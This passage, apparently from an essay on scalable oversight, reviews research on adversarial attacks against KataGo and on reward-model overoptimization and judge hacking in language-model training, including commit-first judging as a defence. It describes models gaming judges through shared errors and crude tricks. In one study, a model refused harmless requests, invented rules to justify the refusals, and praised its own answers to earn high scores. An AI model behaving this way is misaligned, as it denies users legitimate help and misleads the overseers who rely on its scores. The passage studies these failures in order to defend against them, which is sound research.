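KataGo was the strongest open-source Go program when researchers attacked it. Its creator, David Wu, explains how it works in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network, which is the learned judge here, takes a position and produces a list of plausible moves and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. KataGo then plays out the plausible moves, evaluates the positions they lead to, and revises the network's initial output. It also plays huge numbers of games against itself and trains the network to predict the improved moves and the winners.

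Researchers measure this look-ahead in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. KataGo needs only about 64 visits per move to play at a superhuman level.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) chose KataGo for *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, so it can't give KataGo meaningless input the way one can show static to an image classifier. KataGo also trained entirely by playing against itself, so its opponent always benefited from its mistakes. Idealized versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

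The Go experiments test only part of the argument from search. A win against KataGo is a real win under the rules, so the games don't pit a false claim against a true one. The experiments do bear on the fourth premise, that practical amounts of search find a judge's errors, and on the fifth, that retraining doesn't remove all of them.

### An opponent trained against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but couldn't see the weights, so it couldn't use gradients. It started from a random network that would have lost every game to the full program, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions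 of KataGo, then against stronger ones, and finally against versions that looked further ahead.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while the score still favoured the attacker. Training the attacker took about 20 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics chip), or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while its moves could still matter, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

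They ran the same procedure against the patched program and got a second attacker with a completely different trick. It took 2,223 GPU-days, which they put at 14% of KataGo's training. It also beat KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's look-ahead, in visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

With 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Yet this roughly 2,400-fold increase in look-ahead cut the attacker's win rate by only a quarter. Look-ahead probably helps so little because KataGo judges the end of each line of play with the same network, and the error persists until a line reaches the disaster itself.

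The attacker loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This is the best evidence that the attacker exploits a specific weakness in KataGo, because a generally stronger player would beat the amateurs too.

Two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, lost 6.1% and 3.5% of their games to the attacker, which had never trained against them. These rates are low, but an amateur-level player should win practically no games against such programs. The trick transferred much better when a person used it. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and an amateur player according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), learned it from the game records. Without computer help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would make a professional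 virtually certain to beat anyone.

### Groups that form a loop

The attacker gets KataGo to build a chain of stones that forms a loop around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the chain from outside. KataGo could save the chain by capturing the small group, but it evaluates the chain as safe and plays elsewhere. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often reflects the danger only one move before the attacker captures the chain.

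According to Wu, the network has learned rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for loops. For example, players can usually tell whether a group's enclosed empty point is secure by looking at the four points diagonal to it, but this test fails when the group circles back on itself. Loops are so rare in KataGo's games against itself that the network extrapolates wrongly from ordinary groups. Self-play does little to correct this, since an opponent with the same blind spot won't steer the game towards a loop to exploit it.

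### Three defences and the attackers that beat them

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three ways to remove the weakness and trained new attackers against each.

Wu had already begun the first in December 2022, by starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from hand-made positions with a loop on the board. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it used a slightly different loop to win 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

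Tseng and colleagues continued the contest against later networks. One of their attackers found a trick without a loop, which they called the gift attack. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attack and a newer loop attack to KataGo's training. Another loop attacker then beat the May 2024 network.

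The second defence was adversarial training in nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped rising. The researchers then retrained the attacker against the new KataGo. Each version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and kept beating the earlier attackers.

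The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's network was convolutional, so it combined information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that this might explain why KataGo misjudges large loops. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. With 32,768 visits, it played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals.

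The new attackers did as follows. Their compute includes that of any earlier attacker they started from.

| Defended program | New attacker | Attacker's compute as a share of the program's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Loop | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Loop | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
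| Nine rounds of retraining | Loop, from the ninth round | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Loop, trained separately | 5% | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Loop | 467% | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Adapting the original attacker to the transformer took about 410 GPU-days. That is large relative to the transformer's own training only because that training was short, at 563 GPU-days.

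Almost every new attack was another loop, partly because most of the attackers started from an earlier loop attacker. But the separately trained attacker started from a checkpoint that didn't yet use loops and still ended up using one, so the weakness is evidently large and easy to find.

It is also hard to cover with examples. Loops differ in size, in position, in the shape of the group inside, and in how many moves each side needs to capture the other, and Wu describes a combinatorial explosion of such cases. An attacker needs only one case that the network gets wrong, and once it has found one, the attacker's training doesn't reward it for finding the rest.

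KataGo's corrections generalized only partly. After retraining, an attacker that had been winning most games soon lost nearly all of them, but the corrections didn't carry over to the next variant of the attack. KataGo had learned a growing number of specific loops rather than the general concept of a loop, whereas people see all the variants as the same trick and find them about equally easy to stop.

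### What retraining cost each side

The small percentages in the table compare an attacker's compute with all the compute that went into the defended program, most of which was spent learning to play Go. They therefore give less support than they seem to for Tseng and colleagues' conclusion that the balance favours attackers. Of the 28,296 GPU-days behind the nine-round program, 21,681 came before the defence began. Within the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them, so fixing a known trick takes much less compute than finding a new one. Defence is still difficult because there are so many tricks, and a defender that wants to fix them before a real attacker arrives must also spend the compute to find them.

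Retraining made KataGo harder to beat when it looked far ahead. The separately trained attacker stalled at a 4% win rate against 4,096 visits, where the original attacker had reached 97% against the unprotected program. But the retrained program still made errors that an attacker could exploit, since the ninth-round attacker won 59% of games against it at the same setting. That attacker had used 7,337 GPU-days in total, a little over three times as many as the original one, which is hardly prohibitive for nine rounds of work.

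With less look-ahead, the nine rounds gave no measurable protection. At 256 visits, where KataGo is already superhuman, the separately trained attacker was winning more than 60% of games after about 500 GPU-days of training. The original attacker had taken longer to learn to beat an undefended KataGo.

The compute needed to break the hand-made defence didn't rise steadily either. Starting from the May 2023 attacker, the researchers needed about 1,100 more GPU-days to beat the December 2023 network, but only about 290 to beat the May 2024 one. They had changed the training schedule in between, so attackers may have been improving faster than KataGo.

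The nine rounds also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo beat the retrained one in 66% of games. Some of the retrained network's training had to go to strange positions that normal opponents never create, though nothing in the rules of Go requires such a trade-off.

These results don't rule out retraining as a defence. Wang and colleagues thought that much more retraining might make KataGo take too much effort to exploit, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work if attacks take less effort to find. They also propose training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program while the attacker is still learning. In all of their experiments, the attacker trained against frozen versions of KataGo, which gave it time to perfect an attack before the defence could respond.

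Wu more recently told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the loop positions it used to get wrong, but that some particular combination of features will still defeat it. He considers the research problem unsolved. According to KataGo's update log, the main training run switched to transformer networks in August 2026. These networks are stronger than the old ones, but the 2024 experiment gives little reason to expect that the new architecture alone will remove the weakness.

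### Weaker players who are not fooled

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, and had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. The deciding game was a quiet contest over territory. Shin, playing ordinary Go, needed a head start to beat KataGo narrowly, whereas Pelrine had used the loop trick to beat a KataGo bot that had a nine-stone head start.

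The trick fails against people far weaker than either program. Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur who took over KataGo's stones at the critical moment would find the right defence virtually 100% of the time. The amateur would capture the small group inside a loop, or not offer the stones in the gift attack. The test assumes that an all-knowing observer picks the moment, which KataGo can't do itself because its estimated chance of winning stays high until the end. But amateurs beat the original attacker in full games without such an observer.

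This matters for proposals that pit a critic against the deceiver. A player who had learned Go in a different way could easily expose KataGo's errors, but another copy of KataGo almost never could. A critic trained from the same model as the judge may share its blind spots, while a much weaker critic that learned differently could notice mistakes that both miss. The judge would also have to believe the critic. An amateur who warned KataGo about a loop would be contradicting a far stronger player that was 99% sure of winning.

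## Experiments that train a model against a judge that stays fixed

The attackers that beat KataGo trained against frozen copies of it, and most experiments on judges of text also use a frozen judge. Researchers train a model to raise the judge's score, and they track the gold reward separately. Kenton and colleagues' run with one player and no critic is an example. This design is well suited to testing the fourth premise of the argument from search, that practical amounts of search find the judge's errors. It can't test the fifth, that retraining never exhausts those errors, because the judge is never retrained.

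### A large model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people because measuring overoptimization takes more human judgements than they could afford. This gold judge had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a 12-million-parameter proxy chose among ten answers, it picked "A sponge". Among 100 answers, it picked a sentence about tornadoes. The proxy scored this sentence almost four times as high as the sponge, but the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000 answers, it picked a pothole. The gold judge rated the pothole slightly above the sponge, so it makes mistakes too.

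### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Single questions give a ragged picture, but the average over many questions follows a smooth curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the starting model. Gao and colleagues fitted

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

R is the average gain in gold reward over the starting model, and log is the natural logarithm. The constant α determines how fast quality rises at first, and β determines how strongly the proxy's errors lower it as the search continues. Both constants depend on the method and the proxy.

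For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. Best-of-n reaches that divergence with about 1,400 draws, by the earlier formula ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| Draws | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
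| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

Sixteen draws give about four fifths of the largest possible gain. Beyond the peak, quality falls slowly because d grows slowly with n, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion draws per question. With a judge like this one, extra draws in best-of-n mostly waste effort and do little harm. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

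Reinforcement learning can go much further. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The second formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. If a run reached its best quality after 1,000 steps and the trend continued, the model would return to its starting quality at about step 2,700, while the proxy's score kept rising.

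Developers often add a KL penalty to prevent this. In these experiments, with or without the penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### What a better judge buys

A larger proxy moves the peak further out and makes it higher. In reinforcement learning, β fell as proxies grew, while α stayed nearly the same. Since β is in an exponent, a small drop in it can have a large effect. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and raise the best gain from 1.8 to 3.1.

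More data also helps, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Going over the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, whereas using 8,000 different ones helped substantially.

The size of the model that did the searching made little difference. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold reward at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. This is some evidence against the idea that a more capable optimizer always exploits a given judge faster. But the comparison covered only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that neither model could deliberately manipulate its judge. A model that could do so might not follow these curves.

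They found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K).

Their argument treats the quality of each possible answer as a random draw from a Gaussian distribution. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers and gives no information about any others. A developer can therefore at best find the best of about 2M answers, however hard they search, and that answer lies roughly √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the average. This limit is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%.

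The researchers tested the formula with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 draws per question. The peak gold reward followed √log M closely. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, but growth proportional to M or √M clearly did not fit. The pattern held when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels.

The practical advice is to let the KL limit grow with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-n means about ten times as many draws. A defender who collects more data can safely search harder, but the additional gain soon becomes tiny. The theory also assumes that the judge makes the best possible use of its data, in which case too much search is useless but not harmful. Real reward models make worse errors, and the formula doesn't predict how far quality falls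 beyond the peak.

The problem also occurs in methods that train the language model directly on human preferences, without first training a reward model to predict them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods on summarization and found the same rise and fall in quality. Many runs reached their best quality after a quarter of the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, though a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

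### When search brings no improvement at all

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, optimization first improves the model and later harms it. With some judges, the early improvement doesn't occur. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models on school mathematics problems, in 12 pairings with eight frozen judges. Each judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. No pairing raised accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points, about the size of the sampling error. The judge's approval rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it.

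As a control, Wang repeated the training with correct answers as the reward. The larger model then improved by 5.4 points, so the judges probably caused its lack of progress in the original training. The smaller model didn't detectably improve even with correct answers, so its flat results are weaker evidence about the judges.

The wrong answers that the judges accepted were ordinary mistakes. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted the answer.

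The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted had moved 30% of the way from its starting level to 100% after 13 to 49 training steps, depending on the pairing. Each step used 64 answers, so this took very little search, between about 800 and 3,200 answers in total.

Better judges took longer to start accepting more wrong answers, but they eventually did. The table shows how much each judge's acceptance rate for the smaller model's wrong answers had changed by steps 101 to 150.

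| Judge | At the start | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 16% | 47% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 27% | 89% |

Within a family of models, larger judges did better, but judges of about the same size from different families differed widely. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, accuracy stayed flat while approval rose, so the verdict became less informative, but wrong answers did not become more common. With the two weakest judges, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% in one case and 2% in the other. These judges may have scored wrong answers higher than right ones, or training may have favoured a style of writing that damaged the arithmetic. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

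*Better Call Reward* (2026) found a similar gap in a model trained for legal reasoning. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the training reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

### Which errors the search finds

Search easily finds wrong sums because they are common in a small model's ordinary output. Rarer errors are harder to find. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied 14 kinds of crude trick, such as submitting a single bracket in place of a solution. One of their judges accepted the bracket on 63% of problems, even though it could compare each answer with the correct one.

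Before a trick can earn a reward, the model has to produce it and the judge has to accept it. If each training step uses 256 answers, the expected number of rewarded uses per step is

256 × (share of answers that use the trick) × (share of uses that the judge accepts).

Suppose one trick makes up 2% of the model's answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, while another makes up 0.5% and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. The first is rewarded about 3.1 times per step and the second about 1.2 times, so training should lead the model to exploit the first, even though the second is more likely to fool the judge each time it is used.

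To test this, Lyu and colleagues first taught the model to use each trick occasionally, in proportions they controlled. In 12 runs of the main experiment, the model learned to exploit a trick, and it always started with the one that had the highest expected count. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first trick in only six of those runs. Within the 300 steps of a main run, the model never learned to exploit a trick that was expected to earn fewer than 1.9 rewards per step at the start.

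A model that nobody had taught these tricks used one in only 19 of 174,760 ordinary answers, and three training runs against the most vulnerable judge produced no exploitation. The judge's errors were easy to trigger, but practical amounts of search didn't find them. This limits the fourth premise to errors that search can reach from what the model already writes. The limit may be weaker for capable models, which could find a rare trick by reasoning about what a judge would accept, without first producing it by accident.

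Finding one error during training can lead to others. In several runs, a second exploit replaced the first, and the judge accepted the second more often. The expected count at the start of training therefore predicts the first exploit but not the final one.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. The training algorithm compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces each according to how many standard deviations its reward is above the group's average. A trick scores about 2.5 if it is the only rewarded answer in its group, but about 0.5 if it is one of six, because the honest answers raise the average. Results on easy problems can therefore make a judge look safer than it will be on hard ones.

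### Judges that reason before they score

Judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score use more computation but are usually more accurate. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested whether this reasoning prevents overoptimization. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores.

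Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and were then trained further to score accurately. The researchers measured each judge's chance-corrected agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of ordinary answers, where 100 means complete agreement. They then trained language models against each judge for up to 1,200 steps and used the gold judge to score the results.

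| Judge | Agreement on the fixed test | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falls |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with scoring guides written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Falls |
| 8 billion, reasoning, without imitating the gold judge | 86.0 | Falls |
| 4 billion, reasoning, after imitating the gold judge | 85.9 | Rises |
| 8 billion, reasoning, after imitating the gold judge | 89.3 | Rises |

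The fixed test didn't predict which judges would be useful in training. The judge with the highest agreement led to overoptimization, while training against one of the judges with the lowest agreement produced models that the gold judge rated very highly. The test used ordinary answers, on which all five judges did well. During training, the models moved towards answers unlike any in the test, and a judge's behaviour on such answers depends on what it has learned to look for. Among judges that didn't reason, greater size raised the peak in the gold judge's ratings and delayed the fall that followed, but neither size nor a KL penalty prevented that fall.

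The results in the last two rows are less of a solution than they appear. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and found that it had learned to refuse harmless requests, justify each refusal with an invented rule, and praise its own response. All 100 outputs they inspected used this strategy. The gold judge kept giving the strategy high scores even after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to warn against it.

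The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the experiment. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared the Llama model's answers with those of a reference model. The Llama model won 89.6% of comparisons in creative writing, a higher rate than far stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. It won only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a version trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers won 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts.

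The gold judge was probably fooled because the small judge imitated its reasoning. A small judge that copies the gold judge's reasoning is likely to copy its errors too, so a search for the small judge's errors also finds errors in the gold judge. Consistent with this, models trained against judges that reasoned without imitating the gold judge got high scores only from the judge used in training.

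The result also weakens the evidence from gold judges in general. A rising gold score can come from real improvement or from an error both judges share, and the researchers could tell which only by reading the outputs. The search that found this error wasn't large, with training taking about 120 hours on 64 graphics chips, half of them running the judge.

### Errors that other judges share

If judges made unrelated errors, a developer could protect training by requiring several of them to agree. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on school mathematics. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered problems and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. It was then trained to make the answers it had approved more likely. Two rounds of training, each with four answers to each of 128 problems, raised its approval rate from 0.72 to 0.94, while its accuracy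 stayed at about 0.20.

The model judged itself, so training could have made the judge more lenient without changing the answers. Zhou ruled this out by having the original, untrained model score a sample of the wrong answers. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers produced before training and 89% of those produced after. The later answers were shorter on average and looked clean, so padding doesn't explain the increase.

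On the full set of test problems, the trained model accepted 96% of right answers both before and after training, while its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%. The verdict became much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, but wrong answers still had no advantage over right ones.

The accuracy was 0.20 partly because Zhou's experiment deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. It did this because the gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the models could reason and got 76% to 88% of the problems right, the gap was only 9 to 13 points.

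Zhou then gave the 4-billion-parameter model's answers to judges that had played no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion), Llama and Gemma all agree | 44% | 55% |

Even when judges from all three families had to approve, 55% of the wrong answers passed, and the average over three repetitions was 65%. Much of this failure can be explained without shared errors, because three judges making unrelated mistakes at the same individual rates would together still have accepted 47% of the wrong answers after training. The better evidence for shared errors is that training against one judge raised the error rates of all the others, though Llama's rose by only nine points.

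Training against all three judges at once was worse, because it pushed the search towards errors that most judges make. The share of the model's wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by the 14-billion-parameter judge, which took no part in this training, rose from 56% to 85%.

Wang found less transfer. Wrong answers that got past the smallest Qwen judge hardly ever misled a Llama judge that had previously rejected such answers, and only some of those that got past the larger Qwen judges misled it. A weak judge probably makes many errors of its own, so a search against it can stop before finding the errors that other judges share.

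Training against a fixed judge also doesn't lead to exploitation in every run. When Zhou repeated the experiment five times with a Gemma model, approval rose without any gain in accuracy in three runs and didn't rise in the other two. On programming problems, exploitation occurred even without training. Letting a small judge choose among 16 programs widened the gap between its approval and the programs' real success rate from 20 to 59 points.

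### A judge that answers first

Zhou also found a defence that works on these problems. The judge writes down its own answer before it considers the model's, and accepts the model's answer only if the two match. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers. When it was only told to solve the problem itself and reject if unsure, it still accepted 71.9%. The judge could see the model's answer in both cases, so the difference came from committing to its own answer first.

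The wrong total of 31 pictures shows why this works. A judge that only reads the solution sees a series of sensible steps and may let the last one pass. If the judge has already worked out the answer as 41, it has to reject 31, however convincing the solution is. It accepts a wrong answer only if it reached the same wrong answer itself. A judge that solves a share s of the problems in question can therefore accept at most 1 − s of the wrong answers. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, so it could accept at most 7% of the wrong answers.

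The defence also prevented exploitation when used as a training reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The model's accuracy at mathematics barely changed.

This is a good reply to the argument from search wherever it applies, because persuasive writing no longer earns any reward. But when the judge gets a problem wrong, the judge's wrong answer earns the full reward and the right answer earns nothing. That falsehood then outscores every truth, which is the condition for the deceiver to have a real advantage. A judge like Kenton and colleagues', which could solve about two thirds of its problems, would have a ceiling of about one third instead of 7%.

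Zhou saw this limit in programming. When a judge with 8 billion parameters committed to its own solution before judging, the gap between its approval rate and the programs' success rate shrank from 38 to 23 points. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the defence with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short programs in batches of eight, and the search kept the best two from each batch as examples for the next. Half of each program's score came from tests visible to the search and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel ran the search twice on each of four tasks, with 96 programs per run. Two of the tasks produced programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a set of hidden tests.

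| Task | Ordinary judge | Judge that commits to its own solution first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping time intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the first task, the ordinary judge noticed the faulty line, correctly described what it did, and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. Having the judge commit to its own solution first removed the problem, because that solution happened to be correct. On the second task, the judge's solution wrongly accepted badly written durations. In one of the two runs, the programs ended with exactly the same score on the hidden tests as the judge's solution, while their official score was close to perfect.

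A weaker judge can be safer than a stronger one. When Gozel asked each judge to solve the interval task directly, Opus 4.8 succeeded in one of three attempts and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in all three. Under ordinary judging, Haiku let through only 4 faulty programs out of 96. These are small samples on one task, but they suggest that a judge's reliability depends on whether it can do the task at hand rather than on its overall capability.

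Gozel examined 24 judge configurations from eight widely used evaluation frameworks and found that none used the defence by default. Nine included an instruction for the judge to work through the problem with the model's answer already in view, much like the instruction that had failed in Zhou's experiment.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), several rounds of refining a judge's scoring guide failed to improve its agreement with experts on code quality. Changing the order of the judge's output, so that it wrote its reasons before its score, raised exact agreement by 9.3 percentage points, but only to 52%.

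Having the judge commit to an answer first also works only when correct answers match, as they do in arithmetic. Two fair summaries of a long inquiry may share hardly a sentence, so the judge would have to commit to something else, such as a list of points that a fair summary must include. Zhou leaves this to future research. Gozel's check on whether a judge can do a task costs only pennies, but it requires tests or correct answers, and developers most need a judge for tasks where they have neither.

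## Experiments that retrain the judge on what was found against it

If the fifth premise is true, retraining a judge on the outputs that fooled it won't end the problem. Testing this requires an experiment where the judge keeps learning while the search continues.

### A judge that sees four cells

The August 2026 image game, in which a judge sees four of an image's 36 cells, is simple enough to measure both sides exactly. The agent sees the whole image, names one of ten classes and picks the four cells. The judge is a small neural network that scores each class from those cells. There are 58,905 ways to choose four cells from 36, so a computer can try them all and find the class and cells that the judge scores highest. The main measure is how often the agent names the true class.

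The designers used handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and the CIFAR-10 photographs. They also made a "whitened" version of each set, in which all ten classes have the same average image and the same correlations between pixels, so a classifier has to rely on more complex patterns.

They varied the amount of search with a quantilizer, which picks at random among the top-ranked options instead of always taking the best. For each class, the agent ranks the 58,905 selections by the judge's confidence in that class and keeps the top k. It names the class with the highest average confidence over its top k, then shows one of those k selections at random. With k = 1, the agent does a full search. With k = 58,905, it does not search over cells, and it names the class with the highest average confidence across all selections.

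A quantilizer limits the damage that rare errors can do. If it picks at random from the top 1% of selections, it is at most 100 times as likely to make any given selection as it would be if it picked at random from all of them. So if one in 10,000 random selections fools the judge, at most one in 100 of the quantilizer's selections will.

Against a frozen judge that had trained on random cells, more search made the agent's answers less accurate on all six sets of images. The drop from no search to full search ranged from 3.1 points on ordinary digits to 22.8 points on whitened digits. The judge's own accuracy, by contrast, rose at first on five of the six sets, as the agent chose more informative cells, and then fell as the agent began to exploit the judge's errors, much like the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

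Convincing evidence for the true class usually existed. One agent always argued for the answer of a classifier that had seen the whole image. On whitened clothing, it found cells that led the frozen judge to the right answer 96.8% of the time. But when the agent could argue for any class, it chose the true one on only 50.6% of the same images. On about half of them, the best evidence for a false class outscored the best evidence for the true one. This strict inequality gives a deceiver a real advantage, and here a full search measured it directly.

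### What retraining recovered

In the co-trained version, the judge also sees which class the agent has named. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent searches for the class and cells that the current judge scores highest.
2. The judge looks at the named class and the four cells, and gives a probability for each of the ten classes.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the judge's weights to give the true class more probability.
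4. The agent searches again, on new images, against the changed judge.

The judge changes at every step, so a full search would take too long. The agent instead searched 1,296 random selections per image for the first two rows of the table below, and 144 for CIFAR-10. The figures show how often it named the true class. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier that sees the whole image.

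| Images | Frozen judge, no search | Frozen judge, full search | Co-trained judge | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 94.4% | 99.2% |
| Whitened clothing | 72.5% | 50.6% | 75.5% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1% | 40.9% | 44.9% | 70.9% |

Retraining removed much of the exploitation. The agent searched fewer selections against the co-trained judge, which makes retraining look slightly better than it is. But on digits and whitened clothing, the co-trained result is better than the frozen judge's at any amount of search, so the smaller search can't fully explain the improvement. On CIFAR-10, retraining recovered only about half of what was lost under full search.

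More search had done harm with a frozen judge, but it increased accuracy when the judge was retrained. In a second set of runs on whitened clothing, raising the search from 324 to 1,296 selections increased accuracy from 73.6% to 76.6%. On CIFAR-10, going from 144 to 1,296 increased it from 44.9% to 47.0%. These are single runs, so the exact gains are uncertain. A judge retrained on selected evidence can apparently benefit from a better selection.

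Training also did not fall into an endless cycle, and the designers saw no instability. The agent has no memory or weights of its own and only finds its best reply to the current judge, so the whole process amounts to gradient descent on the judge's loss on the evidence selected against it. Training could be less stable with a language model that learns alongside its judge, since the two would then be adjusting to each other.

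### Why a gap remained

The co-trained judge still fell short of the whole-image classifier by 5 points on digits, 22 on whitened clothing and 26 on CIFAR-10. Limited evidence, capacity or search could explain the gap.

Limited evidence would affect even an ideal judge. Four cells of a shirt can look just like four cells of a coat, and an agent that wants to call the shirt a coat will show those cells.

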